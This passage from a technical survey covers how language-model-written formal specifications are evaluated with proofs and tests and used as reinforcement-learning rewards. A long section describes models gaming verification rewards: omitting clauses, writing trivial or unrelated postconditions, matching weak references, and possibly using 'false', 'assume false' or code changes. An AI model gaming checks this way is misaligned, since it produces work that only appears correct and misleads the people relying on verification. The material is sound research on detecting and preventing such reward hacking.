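Agarwal and colleagues do not use a reference contract. Their benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, and they label the tests with the site's verdicts.

Official contest tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input designed to break someone else's program that has already passed the official tests. Inputs that the site rejects become invalid-input tests, and those it accepts become valid-input tests. The attacked program then runs on each accepted input, and its output becomes a correct-output or wrong-output test, depending on the site checker's verdict.

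The wrong outputs are therefore mistakes that real programs made after passing the official tests. Agarwal and colleagues also filter the invalid inputs. In a problem about sticks, they discard an input with the word "hello" in place of a number, because it would fail before it reached the precondition. They keep an input with a stick of length −1, because only the precondition can exclude it. On average, a problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

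For each test, the evaluation program first uses Verus to try to prove that the contract accepts the case or that it rejects it. If both attempts fail, the program translates the contract into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For example, a "for all" over a bounded range becomes a loop. This works because a test fixes all the inputs and outputs. Running the code settled many postcondition tests that Verus could not decide symbolically. A test remains indeterminate if the code crashes or runs out of time.

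A contract solves a problem only if it passes every test. The table compares models' scores under this rule with the scores they would have received if the tests had used only valid inputs and correct outputs.

| Model | Valid inputs and correct outputs only | All four kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
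| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex loses almost 19 percentage points when the tests include cases that the contract must reject, which means many of its contracts accept too much. The setup may contribute to this, because a model writing a contract could check it against three sample tests, all of which were cases to accept. The last three models score low mainly because many of their contracts did not compile.

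When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a faulty contract, it had usually still understood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that, of 187 problems with faulty contracts where every input had a single correct output, the model solved 153 in Python. It was also inconsistent across three attempts at the whole benchmark, solving 75.6% of the problems at least once but only 34.8% every time.

Asking a model to judge the contracts was a poor substitute for testing them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of the 191 contracts that compiled but failed at least one test.

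The number of tests matters too. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many faulty contracts smaller suites would have caught. For most kinds of test, a few dozen per problem would have caught nearly as many as the full suite. The number caught levelled off most slowly for tests with correct outputs, which were still revealing new failures for some models at 50 to 75 tests. A postcondition that is too strict may reject only an unusual correct answer, so the suite must contain that answer to catch the fault.

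### Proof and tests on the same contracts

Wang and colleagues applied both methods to the same contracts, so their study shows what each one misses. They ran four generation workflows with five models, with and without worked examples in the prompt, though not every model ran in every workflow. They ran each of the 18 resulting configurations on 762 tasks. This produced 13,716 artifacts in total, which are Verus files containing code, a contract and proof hints. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, and 7,081 of these contained the required function.

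The researchers wrote four proof obligations without guards for each artifact, one for each clause of the two checks. An obligation is "proved" if Verus finds a proof, "rejected" if Verus finishes without finding one, and "unresolved" if Verus does not finish even after retries with more time. A rejected obligation may still be true.

Contract comparison was one of three semantic checks. The second looked for vacuous contracts, and the third ran tests. The 11,641 test cases were 4,716 correct outputs, 4,028 wrong outputs and 2,897 invalid inputs. A language model and simple rules proposed the cases. Verus and the reference implementation then confirmed the labels.

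| Check | Reason for a flag | Accepted artifacts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Verus proves that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true | 104 |
| Tests | the contract fails a test case | 1,672 |
| Contract comparison | Verus rejects at least one of the four obligations | 3,765 |

Only 2,995 accepted artifacts, or 42.3%, passed all three checks. At least one check flagged 3,790, and the other 296 had no flags but at least one incomplete check. Passing contract comparison requires proofs of all four implications, so the contracts of those 42.3% are equivalent to their references. The true share of equivalent contracts could be considerably higher, because an equivalent contract can still be flagged when a proof attempt fails.

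Some flags have stronger evidence than others. A vacuity flag is backed by a proof, and a failed test usually provides a counterexample, but these two kinds of flag account for only 44.7% of the flagged artifacts.

Tests rarely found a problem that contract comparison had missed. Contract comparison had also flagged 1,666 of the 1,672 artifacts that failed a test. The tests were still useful for turning many failed proofs into concrete counterexamples. But passing them was weak evidence of equivalence. Of the 4,749 artifacts that passed every available test, Verus proved that 78.7% satisfied the strength check, 71.0% the converse check and 63.2% both.

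Tests and proofs both rely on the same reference, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the reference is wrong, both can give the wrong answer. Seventeen artifacts had vacuous contracts that Verus proved equivalent to their references, so those references were vacuous too.

Verifier acceptance was some evidence of quality. Verus proved equivalence for 46.8% of accepted artifacts, compared with 14.5% of those that compiled but failed verification. But acceptance was a poor way to compare systems. With the model Qwen-Coder, the workflow StarVerus had an acceptance rate 20.6 percentage points higher than VeruSAGE's, yet the two differed by at most half a point on either check or on equivalence. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus had a slightly higher acceptance rate than StarVerus, 77.0% against 73.4%, but about 12.6% of its postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

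Adding worked examples to the prompt raised acceptance and most quality scores, and it helped more with the strength check than with the converse check. Each configuration had only one attempt per task, so the study does not show how much these results would vary between runs.

### Which changes the tests catch

Wang and colleagues also evaluated the tests, using the contracts they had altered without changing the code. They started from 395 accepted artifacts that were equivalent to their references and passed every test. Each variant changed one part of a contract, for example by deleting a clause or replacing n ≥ 0 with n > 0. They kept a variant only if Verus still accepted the artifact and confirmed the direction of the change, which left 943 variants.

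| Change to the contract | Check it fails | Test that can expose it | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (narrower) precondition | strength | valid input | 391 of 394 |
| Weaker (looser) postcondition | strength | wrong output | 334 of 415 |
| Weaker (wider) precondition | converse | invalid input | 46 of 62 |
| Stronger (stricter) postcondition | converse | correct output | 0 of 72 |

The tests caught 90% of the changes that violate the strength check but only 34% of those that violate the converse check. These rates apply to artificial edits that survived the selection process, and Wang and colleagues caution against using them to estimate how many natural defects the tests would find.

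Some changes went undetected because the tests did not isolate individual clauses. In one task, the researchers deleted the precondition clause N > 0, which allowed the contract to accept N = 0. But every invalid input in the suite also violated another clause, which required the array to have length N, so the contract still rejected them all. Loosened postconditions can go undetected in the same way when each wrong output breaks several requirements. Wang and colleagues recommend invalid inputs that each violate a different constraint, and wrong outputs that each break a different guarantee.

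They also recommend recording why an invalid input failed. Their suite counts an invalid input as rejected if the code crashes on it, even when the precondition admits the input, so a crash can hide a missing constraint.

The 72 stricter postconditions escaped for a more basic reason. Suppose the reference implementation of the search task scans from the left. For a = [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, the suite records the correct output i = 1. A model also writes a left-to-right scan, and the researchers tighten its postcondition to require the leftmost position. Verus still accepts the code, and no test can fail:

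1. The correct-output test passes, because i = 1 is the leftmost position.
2. The wrong-output tests pass, because a stricter postcondition still forbids everything the original one did.
3. The invalid-input tests pass, because the precondition has not changed.

The witness against the contract is i = 2, which is correct but missing from the suite. The same argument applies to all 72 variants if the code in the original artifact returns the same outputs as the reference implementation. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption.

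If a task allows more than one correct output for the same input, the suite needs to include different ones. Adding more inputs would not help as long as one program supplies all the correct outputs. The contest hacks that Agarwal and colleagues collected can provide different correct outputs, because they come from many contestants' programs and the site's checker can accept more than one answer. With a reference contract, one could also search directly for other outputs that Q allows.

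### What the failed direction says about the cause

A failed clause can also help locate the mistake. Of the 3,765 artifacts that contract comparison flagged in Wang and colleagues' study, 599 (15.9%) failed obligations only in the strength check. For these, the generated contract is the first place to look, and a failed test can show what to change. The precondition needs to be wider if the contract excludes a valid input, and the postcondition needs to be tighter if it allows a wrong output. Wang and colleagues suggest giving such cases back to the model and verifying the revised contract.

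Misu and colleagues tested this kind of feedback with three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and one of their own. Their tool scores each part of the contract separately, which shows an agent what to revise and in which direction. With the feedback, all three agents succeeded on more tasks, writing contracts that accepted most correct outputs and rejected most wrong ones. The researchers measured this on tests the agents had not seen, so an agent could not have succeeded just by memorizing the feedback cases.

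Another 1,599 of the flagged Verus artifacts (42.5%) failed obligations only in the converse check. Verus had proved that these contracts were at least as strong as their references. It had also verified the code against the contracts, so running the code can't reveal a violation of the stricter postcondition. If the extra requirement belongs to the task, the reference is missing something.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat this pattern as a reason to review the reference, especially when it recurs across models. They note that the direction helps prioritize inspection but does not establish which contract is defective. Agreement between models is also imperfect evidence. Several models might generate contracts that require the leftmost position in the search task because left-to-right scans are common, and the reference would still be right to allow any position.

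The researchers used five signals to choose references for review. One was a direct check for whether the reference was vacuous, and two were indirect checks based on vacuous generated contracts. The other two flagged tasks with at least six accepted artifacts if at least 80% of those artifacts, from three or more models, had the same kind of stronger postcondition or wider precondition.

These signals selected 61 of the 762 references. Two judges independently compared each one with its implementation and agreed on 57. A domain expert then reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. The review found 36 candidate defects:

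| Candidate defect | References |
|---|---|
| Missing guarantee about the result | 20 |
| Incorrect constraint, such as a wrong range | 7 |
| Vacuous contract | 6 |
| Property that a Verus contract cannot express | 3 |

This is a high yield, but the signals were designed to pick out suspicious references, so it does not mean that 59% of the benchmark's references are defective. Nobody reviewed the other 701. The judges also compared each reference with its implementation instead of the task description. A reference may leave out some of the implementation's behavior on purpose, which is why Wang and colleagues call the defects "candidates".

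This review led to the `min_array` repair, after which 10 of 11 artifacts became equivalent to the reference. According to a comment in the reference, the guarantee was missing because the reference had been translated from Dafny. The researchers restored the guarantee, along with the loop invariants needed to prove it, and Verus accepted the unchanged implementation.

Wang and colleagues present this as a case study and do not estimate how often such repairs would work. They recommend adopting a shared guarantee only if the task requires it and the existing implementation still verifies, because proving that an implementation satisfies a guarantee does not show that the task requires it. The test labels then need rechecking, because an output that the old reference allowed may now be wrong.

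## Rewarding one-way strength in training, and how it can be gamed

An automated check can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to the same task, the check scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If defective contracts score well, training makes them more common, so a loophole that would cause a few errors in a benchmark can come to dominate the trained model's output.

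### Three rewards for Dafny contracts

In *Re:Form*, the model receives a Dafny program without its contracts and loop invariants and has to return the whole program with them filled in. The paper uses this format because models were bad at indicating where separate clauses belonged in the code.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced most of the data by translating about 16,300 Python programs into Dafny and writing their contracts, with up to ten rounds of repair based on Dafny's error messages. Another 1,200 programs came from public Dafny code. People designed the prompts and spot-checked some proofs, but no one wrote or reviewed each contract, so another model wrote most of the references in this experiment.

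The researchers trained five Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate 3,000 examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then used 4,500 other programs and up to three rewards:

- The syntax reward requires the program to compile.
- The verification reward requires Dafny to accept it.
- The subset reward requires the generated contract to be at least as strong as the reference. Dafny has to prove P ⇒ P′ and P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q), which together are the strength check.

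For each program, the model sampled four answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A flawed contract can therefore become more likely even with a low reward, as long as the other three contracts get lower ones. If all four get the same reward, none has an advantage.

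### What the verification reward produced

The table gives results on 512 programs that the models had not seen in training. "Verified" is the share of answers that Dafny accepted, and "as strong" is the share with a contract at least as strong as the reference. The subset columns are for models that received all three rewards.

| Model size | Verified, fine-tuning only | Verified, verification reward | Verified, subset reward added | As strong, fine-tuning only | As strong, verification reward | As strong, subset reward added |
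|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 92.8% | 65.8% | 18.0% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| 1.5B | 41.6% | 86.0% | 72.4% | 22.1% | 27.0% | 40.4% |
| 3B | 48.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 7B | 53.3% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 27.9% | 30.7% | 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% | 92.6% | 85.9% | 34.2% | 37.3% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward alone, the smallest model's share of verified answers rose from 33.6% to 92.8%, higher than any larger model's, but its contracts hardly got stronger. *Re:Form* reports that the share of contracts at least as strong as the reference kept falling during this training, although the values in the table are still slightly above those for fine-tuning. The ratio of these contracts to verified answers fell sharply, from 0.54 to 0.40 for the 14B model and from 0.54 to 0.22 for the 0.5B model.

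The models had learned to leave out clauses that Dafny might fail to prove, because a single unproved clause forfeits the whole verification reward and a missing clause carries no penalty. In their place, some contracts stated facts unrelated to the program. A constructor for a game board guaranteed that 500 ≤ 5000 and that "abc" equals "abc". A method that converts expressions to reverse Polish notation guaranteed that each element of the result "is a number, or `true`". A filter that checks only for the literal postcondition `true` would miss all of these.

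A less obvious example is a search for a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. The reference specification requires the grid to contain a princess and the result to be her position. The specification written by the model trained on the verification reward requires only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the grid's size, so a program that always returns (−1, −1) satisfies it.

### What the subset reward changed

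Adding the subset reward lowered verification rates but made the contracts considerably stronger. For the 14B model, 55.3% of contracts were at least as strong as the reference, compared with 37.3% under the verification reward. The ratio of these contracts to verified answers rose to 0.64.

The gain carried over to harder programs, though the rates were low. On 300 programs assembled from several interacting functions, reinforcement learning raised the 14B model's verification rate from 8.3% to 14.0%, and its share of contracts at least as strong as the reference from 4.7% to 7.7%. These figures come from a version with two extra terms in the training objective that encourage varied answers and keep the model close to its starting point.

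Trivial contracts also became rare. Of a 3B model's 115 failures after this training, the researchers classed only 4 as trivial contracts, 60 as weak contracts, and 51 as contracts that Dafny could not verify. The "weak" group includes cases where the comparison failed to parse, so 60 probably overstates the number of contracts that were weaker than the reference.

The princess example shows that a contract can also look stronger than it is. After training with the subset reward, the model wrote a contract that also covers grids without a princess, and *Re:Form* presents it as strictly stronger than the reference. It makes two guarantees:

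1. If the result is (−1, −1), the grid has no princess.
2. If neither coordinate is −1, the result is the position of a princess.

Neither guarantee covers (−1, 0), so a program that always returns it satisfies the printed contract even when there is a princess to find. The reference forbids that output, so the strength check should fail. It could still pass if the printed contract is incomplete, or if the researchers insert the comparison clauses into the program before running Dafny. If Dafny can use the method's body there, it only has to prove the implication for outputs that this code returns, and (−1, 0) may not be one of them.

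### Reasons to reward strength alone

The main argument for a one-way reward is that a program that meets a contract stronger than the reference also meets the reference. If the goal is correct code, an evaluator need not penalize a contract for demanding more.

A one-way reward also lets a model improve on a poor reference. In one example in *Re:Form*, a method multiplies each number in a list by a fixed factor. The trained model's contract gave the exact value of every output element, which neither the reference nor any of 128 samples from the fine-tuned model did. An equivalence reward would have penalized this contract, because the reference does not imply it. With references that Claude wrote and nobody reviewed one by one, such cases are likely to be common.

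The given code also limits how strong a contract can get, because the verification reward requires the contract to allow every output that the code returns. The subset reward requires it to forbid every output that the reference forbids. Any contract that meets both requirements gets the full reward. A model can game the reward by evading one of the requirements, or by producing a contract that meets both but is no use to anyone else.

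### Escaping the limit set by the code

The postcondition `false` passes the strength check, but the verification reward normally rules it out, since no terminating program satisfies it. *Re:Form* also trained a variant with only the syntax and subset rewards, which removes this protection.

The researchers introduced the variant because the verification reward discourages exploration. They took 128 samples per program and counted a postcondition as new if it ruled out outputs that the fine-tuned model's 128 samples, taken together, still allowed. The variant found at least one new postcondition for more than 17% of programs, compared with about 8% for the main model. Its contracts were about as strong as the main model's, and its verification rate was somewhat lower but still higher than the fine-tuned model's.

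The researchers report no contradictory postconditions from this variant, so the exploit is only a possibility there. The novelty measure could be exploited in the same way, because `false` would count as new for almost any program unless the measure includes only contracts that verify. The researchers did prevent a model from scoring on novelty by repeating its precondition as a postcondition.

Huang and colleagues observed something close to this exploit when they removed the verification requirement from their reward, which scores contracts by how many wrong outputs they reject. With a 1.5B model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of programs that verified fell below the fine-tuned model's 1.7%. The model had learned to write strict contracts that its code could not be shown to meet.

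A model could also escape the limit by changing the code, because its output in *Re:Form* is a complete program that includes the method's body as well as the contract. The prompt prohibits modifying the given lines, but the paper describes no automatic comparison with the original code and no penalty for a change. It also reports no cases of this exploit.

The model could game the reward by changing the program in two ways. It could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that is easier to verify. If the new program verifies against a contract that passes the strength check, it still meets the reference specification, but the contract no longer describes the program the model was given. Adding `assume false` to the body would be worse, because Dafny would then accept any postcondition, including `false`, which would also pass the strength check. Huang and colleagues block both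 by giving zero reward to any answer that changes the implementation or contains an `assume` statement.

### Restating one implementation

A contract can satisfy both limits and still be too specific. If the given program for the search task scans from the left, the leftmost-index contract verifies and gets the full reward, the same as the reference contract would. A strength reward therefore doesn't discourage the stricter contract, and a model may well produce it instead, because copying what the code does is often easier than working out what the task requires.

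Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the contract is for. *Re:Form* asks models to describe the given code as precisely as possible, so the leftmost-index contract is a good answer for that purpose but a poor one for judging other programs.

A contract that restates the code also preserves its bugs. In a small test, the researchers gave a trained model an absolute-value function that returns x even when x is negative. The model wrote that the result must be non-negative and equal to x or −x, and Dafny rejected the code. Rejection is the most useful outcome a contract could produce here, but it would lose the verification reward, while the postcondition "the result equals x" would earn it. The subset reward would not necessarily help, because the references in the training data also had to verify against the code, so a reference can't forbid a bug that its code contains.

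### Easy wins over weak references

A contract only has to be as strong as the reference to earn the full reward, so the clearest observed exploit is simply to match a weak reference.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `true` or `false`. The reference requires a matching item to exist if the result is `true` but doesn't constrain the result `false`, so a method that always returns `false` satisfies it. A model trained with a version of the subset reward added the condition that the result must be `true` if the first item matches. This contract is provably stronger than the reference and gets the full reward, but a method that looks only at the first item still satisfies it.

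From that point on, improving the contract doesn't increase the reward, even if the contract becomes complete and requires `true` exactly when a match exists anywhere in the list. Once all the samples for a program pass the check, their advantages are all zero.

One of the outputs that *Re:Form* presents as new has a similar weakness. The method counts "problem students" in a list of enrollments. The model found an informative loop invariant, but the method's postconditions only require the count to be between 0 and the number of enrollments, so a method that always returns 0 would satisfy them. The invariant helps Dafny check this method's body, but a caller can't rely on it.

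A bad reference can also penalize a sensible contract. For a program that processes weather data, the reference requires humidity and pressure, as well as temperature, to be at least −273.15, absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The generated contract requires humidity and pressure to be at least 0. *Re:Form* lists this as an example of a weak contract, and it does formally fail P ⇒ P′, for instance at a humidity of −10, but no real measurement has that value.

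Weak contracts cause the same problem when people supply the contract and the model writes only the code. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models on Dafny tasks of this kind, and the average verification reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of the increase came from programs that met loose contracts without solving the intended problems. Tan then removed underspecified and vulnerable tasks, which makes the later gain more believable, though it was smaller. On the cleaned set, a training method that let the model respond to Dafny's errors raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

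### Using the program's behavior instead of a reference

Two projects from 2026 avoid weak references by checking contracts in both directions without a reference contract. The method of Huang and colleagues, SpecRL, uses the given program as the standard. It prepares the tests before training:

1. A language model proposes about five inputs for a method.
2. The program runs on each input, and the output is recorded as correct.
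3. The language model proposes about three wrong outputs for each input, chosen to get past a loose contract.

After the removal of duplicates and broken tests, each training program has about 12 wrong outputs on average. During training, the reward is the sum of four parts:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains readable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies | 0.30 |
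| The contract rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × the share rejected |

Each part depends on the ones above it. Verification shows that the contract allows what the program does, and the tests measure how much else the contract allows. A contract that excludes an input counts as accepting every output for that input, so a narrow precondition also lowers the reward.

Without a further rule, a contract with the postcondition `true` would still earn 0.50 for verifying, while a meaningful contract that compiled but did not verify would earn 0.20. Early in training, when proofs often fail, the trivial contract would therefore score higher than the others in its group. Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving trivial contracts a reward of zero.

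They compared this reward with a version of the subset reward, using the same starting models. The table shows the 7B models' results on 232 difficult programs, with eight attempts per program.

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Subset-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

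With the subset-style reward, the model rejected slightly fewer wrong outputs than it had after fine-tuning, which fits the explanation that a yes-or-no reward stops helping once a contract passes. The middle column favors SpecRL because it measures what SpecRL trained on. The last column is a more independent comparison, but the two rewards differ by only three programs there, 21 against 18. With a single attempt per program, the gap is wider, at 5.9% against 3.0%.

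In the search example, a contract's reward rose with each additional wrong output it rejected. The subset-style contract rejected five of the eight wrong outputs, and the SpecRL model produced the complete contract, which rejected all eight.

However, SpecRL makes the problem of restated implementations worse. For a = [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, a left-to-right scan returns 1. SpecRL would treat 2 as a wrong output because this program never returns it. The correct contract accepts 2, so it would lose reward, while the stricter leftmost-index contract would not. The subset reward doesn't penalize the stricter contract, but SpecRL would reward it more than the correct one. This suits SpecRL's stated aim of describing existing code, but it would be the wrong reward for a model meant to write contracts for a task with several correct answers.

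### Using tests of the task

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem description instead of a program, and its models write Lean contracts without seeing an implementation. It uses all four kinds of test: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. The correct outputs come from independent reference solutions.

Lean can't run every postcondition, since some contain a "for all" over infinitely many values. The usual alternative is to prove a separate theorem for each test, which is too slow for training. An AuXSpec contract therefore has a declarative postcondition, which states what a correct output is and is used for proofs, and an executable one for the tests. A theorem can then establish that the two agree on all valid inputs.

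The reward depends on the first stage that a contract fails:

| First failure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0.1 |
| Fails a test | 0.2 |
| Does not match the fixed set of tests | 0.1 |
| Restates a computation instead of specifying the result | 0.1 |
| Other faults found by a language-model judge | 0.4 |
| None | 1 |

A contract that passes the tests but restates an algorithm gets a smaller reward than one that fails a test. Wang, Yuan and colleagues chose this reward by replaying answers from training, some of which contained such contracts. A reward of 0.3 would have encouraged restated algorithms, because it gave them a positive advantage on problems where no answer passed every stage. With a reward of 0.1, their average advantage was negative in every group.

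A test counts only if it uses something the model wrote. The model gets zero reward if it special-cases the test inputs or returns a contract unchanged when asked to repair it.

On 300 held-out problems, reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable contracts on a single attempt from 10.1% to 58.6% for a 9B model and from 18.7% to 65.7% for a 27B model. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.7%. The results on VERINA are more informative because that benchmark compares contracts with human-reviewed references in both directions, whereas the acceptance criteria for the 300 problems used the same kinds of tests and judgments as the reward. With test cases in the prompt, the 9B model rose from 37.3% to 87.0% on VERINA, and the 27B model rose from 57.3% to 91.9%.

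The double postcondition can also be gamed. The tests run only the executable version, and training did not require a proof that it agreed with the declarative one, so a model could pair a careful executable postcondition with a loose declarative one. The models seem to have done this rarely, as the researchers later proved agreement for 99.2% of the accepted contracts. Agreement does not show that either version matches the task, which an expert review of 100 accepted contracts helps to check. The review confirmed 90, and all the errors were in the preconditions.

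As with the Verus test suites, a contract that is too strict can still pass if the reference solutions give only one of several correct outputs. Only the language-model judge could then detect the problem.

### A second program as evidence of weakness

A reward based on tests can miss a loose contract if no test includes a wrong output that the contract allows. To show more firmly that a contract is weak, the tool in *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) finds a different program that verifies against the same contract, and an input on which the two programs return different results. Anyone can check this certificate by running Dafny again.

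One example is a method that computes the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its contract is labeled strong in the benchmark it comes from, but it only guarantees that the result is not negative. The tool replaced the method's body with "return 0", and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

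The search makes small changes to the program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on inputs that satisfy the precondition. The crudest change, replacing the whole body with default values such as 0, was the most productive and exposed 68.7% of a sample of 431 weak contracts. A program that ignores its inputs would therefore satisfy most of these contracts.

The tool shows that a contract is strong by having Dafny prove, from the contract alone, that two calls with the same input must return the same output. It automatically settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. A language-model agent produced certificates for nearly all the rest, and the same validator checked those certificates. In total, 3,323 contracts were weak and 587 were strong.

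These results suggest that weak references are common in model-written data. In one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, language models wrote the contracts, and each label records how a contract was produced. Among its single-method files, 252 of the 359 contracts labeled strong were weak. The human labels in the other benchmark were more accurate, but 19 contracts that people had labeled strong were weak. Running such a tool on the references before training would show where a subset reward is too easy to earn.

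Rewarding a model for certificates of strength would teach it to remove every choice that the task leaves open. Silva and colleagues call a contract strong only if it allows exactly one output for every admitted input. For [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, the search contract allows both 1 and 2, so it counts as weak, although the task permits either answer. The leftmost-index contract, which allows only 1, counts as strong.

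It could also earn them by narrowing the precondition. If the search contract admits only arrays without duplicates, k has exactly one position and the contract becomes strong by this definition, but it no longer covers [4, 7, 7]. An evaluator can't detect this loss from the contract alone, because the definition applies only to inputs that the contract admits. The evaluator has to test P ⇒ P′ against a reference or supply a valid input that the contract wrongly excludes.

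## Requiring equivalence: the gaming it stops and the gaming it leaves

An evaluator with a reference can require all four clauses at once, so that only a contract equivalent to the reference passes. CLEVER, the Lean benchmark published in May 2025, works this way and requires the model to prove equivalence instead of estimating it with tests.

### The two proofs CLEVER requires

Thakur and colleagues took CLEVER's tasks from HumanEval. For each task, a model writes a specification without seeing the reference specification, then has to prove that the two are equivalent. It also has to write a Lean program and prove that the program satisfies the reference specification. A task counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs. In the original evaluation, the models had 600 seconds per task.

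Problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers, illustrates an equivalence proof. The reference requires result − x − y = 0, which Thakur and colleagues chose because it hides the obvious program. One model wrote the specification "the result is x + y". The proof shows that any program that satisfies one specification also satisfies the other, which only takes rearranging the equation.

In the original evaluation, problem 53 was the only task that any system solved end to end. The best results for the separate stages were 3 certified specifications and 14 certified programs. In May 2026, Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard* still listed problem 53 as the only task any submitted method had solved.

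### What the second implication closes

A strength reward gives full marks to any contract at least as strong as the reference, including one with the postcondition `false`. Requiring equivalence accepts only contracts that mean the same as the reference, so it rejects both `false` and the leftmost-index contract. A model also can't gain by making its code easier to verify, because the comparison does not involve the code.

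Requiring equivalence also stops models from easily beating weak references, but it rejects correct contracts that are stronger than the reference. In the earlier example of a search for a named item, the reference let a method always return `false`, and a model earned full marks by adding one small condition. Under equivalence that contract fails, but so does the complete, correct contract, because only a contract as weak as the reference passes.

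The completeness of the reference therefore matters more than it does for a one-way check. Thakur and colleagues give an example from FVAPPS, an earlier benchmark with automatically generated specifications. The task is to find the smallest number of coins that wins every vote in an election. The theorems only require that the cost is not negative, stays below a certain sum and is zero in some simple cases. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all of them. If these theorems were the reference, a model would have to leave out the main requirement to pass the equivalence check.

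The comparison also has to include the precondition. As a control, *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one in its tests, but admitted none of the inputs the task requires. An equivalence proof that covers only the postconditions could also miss this defect.

### Two impossible specifications count as equivalent

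A CLEVER specification is a single statement S(f, x) about a program f and an input x. The contract (P, Q) corresponds to the statement P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)). If S is the reference and S′ the generated specification, the model has to prove

∀f. (∀x. S(f, x)) ⇔ (∀x. S′(f, x)).

The theorem means that exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications. It is the two-way version of the program-level form described earlier, and it has the same weakness. If no program satisfies the reference, the left side is false for every f, and any other specification that no program satisfies is equivalent to it. A single input for which no output is acceptable makes a specification unsatisfiable, because a program has to satisfy it at every input.

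Suppose the search task has these two specifications, neither of which has a precondition:

- Reference: i is a valid index and a[i] = k.
- Generated: i is a valid index.

The reference is impossible to satisfy for k = 5 in [4, 7, 7]. The generated specification is impossible to satisfy for the empty array, which has no valid index. So no program satisfies either specification, which makes the theorem true. Yet for [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, the generated specification allows i = 0 and the reference forbids it.

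The specification `false` would also pass against this reference. An audit of CLEVER, discussed below, describes at least a dozen of the benchmark's references as unsatisfiable for some input. A model that answered every task with `false`, and could prove the resulting theorems, would therefore have certified more specifications than any system in the original evaluation.

### A feasible reference removes the loophole

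If both specifications are feasible and constrain a program at x only through its output f(x), the program-level theorem is as strict as the pointwise form, which compares them at each input and output. The proof applies the earlier argument about these two forms of the strength check in both directions. If one specification allows an output y₀ for x₀ and the other forbids it, a function that satisfies the first can be changed to return y₀ at x₀. The changed function still satisfies the first specification but not the second, so the theorem is false. These are mathematical functions, as in Lean's theorem, so they need not be computable.

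The evaluator only has to know that one of the two specifications is feasible. If the reference is feasible, some function satisfies it. By the program-level theorem, that function also satisfies the generated specification, which is therefore feasible too. Proving that a reference is feasible closes the loophole for every model that the evaluator later compares with it.

CLEVER's end-to-end score already has this protection, because its last step is a proof that some program satisfies the reference. Vacuous equivalence can raise only the separate count of certified specifications.

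### The two vacuous proofs and how to prevent them

In their audit of CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues found two vacuous equivalence proofs, both by Claude. In entry 67, the reference has no precondition to exclude malformed input, and it requires the existence of something that does not exist for such input. In entry 160, which evaluates an arithmetic expression, the benchmark supplies a helper function that returns no value on division by zero. Both specifications were impossible for any program to satisfy on some input, so Lean correctly accepted the theorems.

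Sosso and colleagues propose fixing the benchmark by either using a pointwise theorem or requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification. If the model has already proved the program-level theorem, one program is enough, because the theorem implies that a program satisfying one specification also satisfies the other.

The pointwise theorem would reject the search example above, but it still accepts two specifications that are impossible in the same way, and it can reject a correct specification that defines a function by recurrence. Thakur and colleagues give an example that requires f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(n + 2) = f(n) + f(n + 1). Only the Fibonacci function satisfies this for every n, so the specification is equivalent to "f(n) is the nth Fibonacci number". But the two can differ at a single input. A function with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 2 satisfies the recurrence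 for f(2), although the correct value of f(2) is 1.

Several CLEVER references use recurrences, so requiring a program seems the better fix for this benchmark. It takes more work, because someone has to write the program and prove it correct.

### The audit of CLEVER

Sosso and colleagues ran three coding agents on all 161 tasks. Each attempt had a time limit of one hour, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower hardware. If an agent could not prove equivalence, it had to report whether its own specification was wrong, the reference was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the description.

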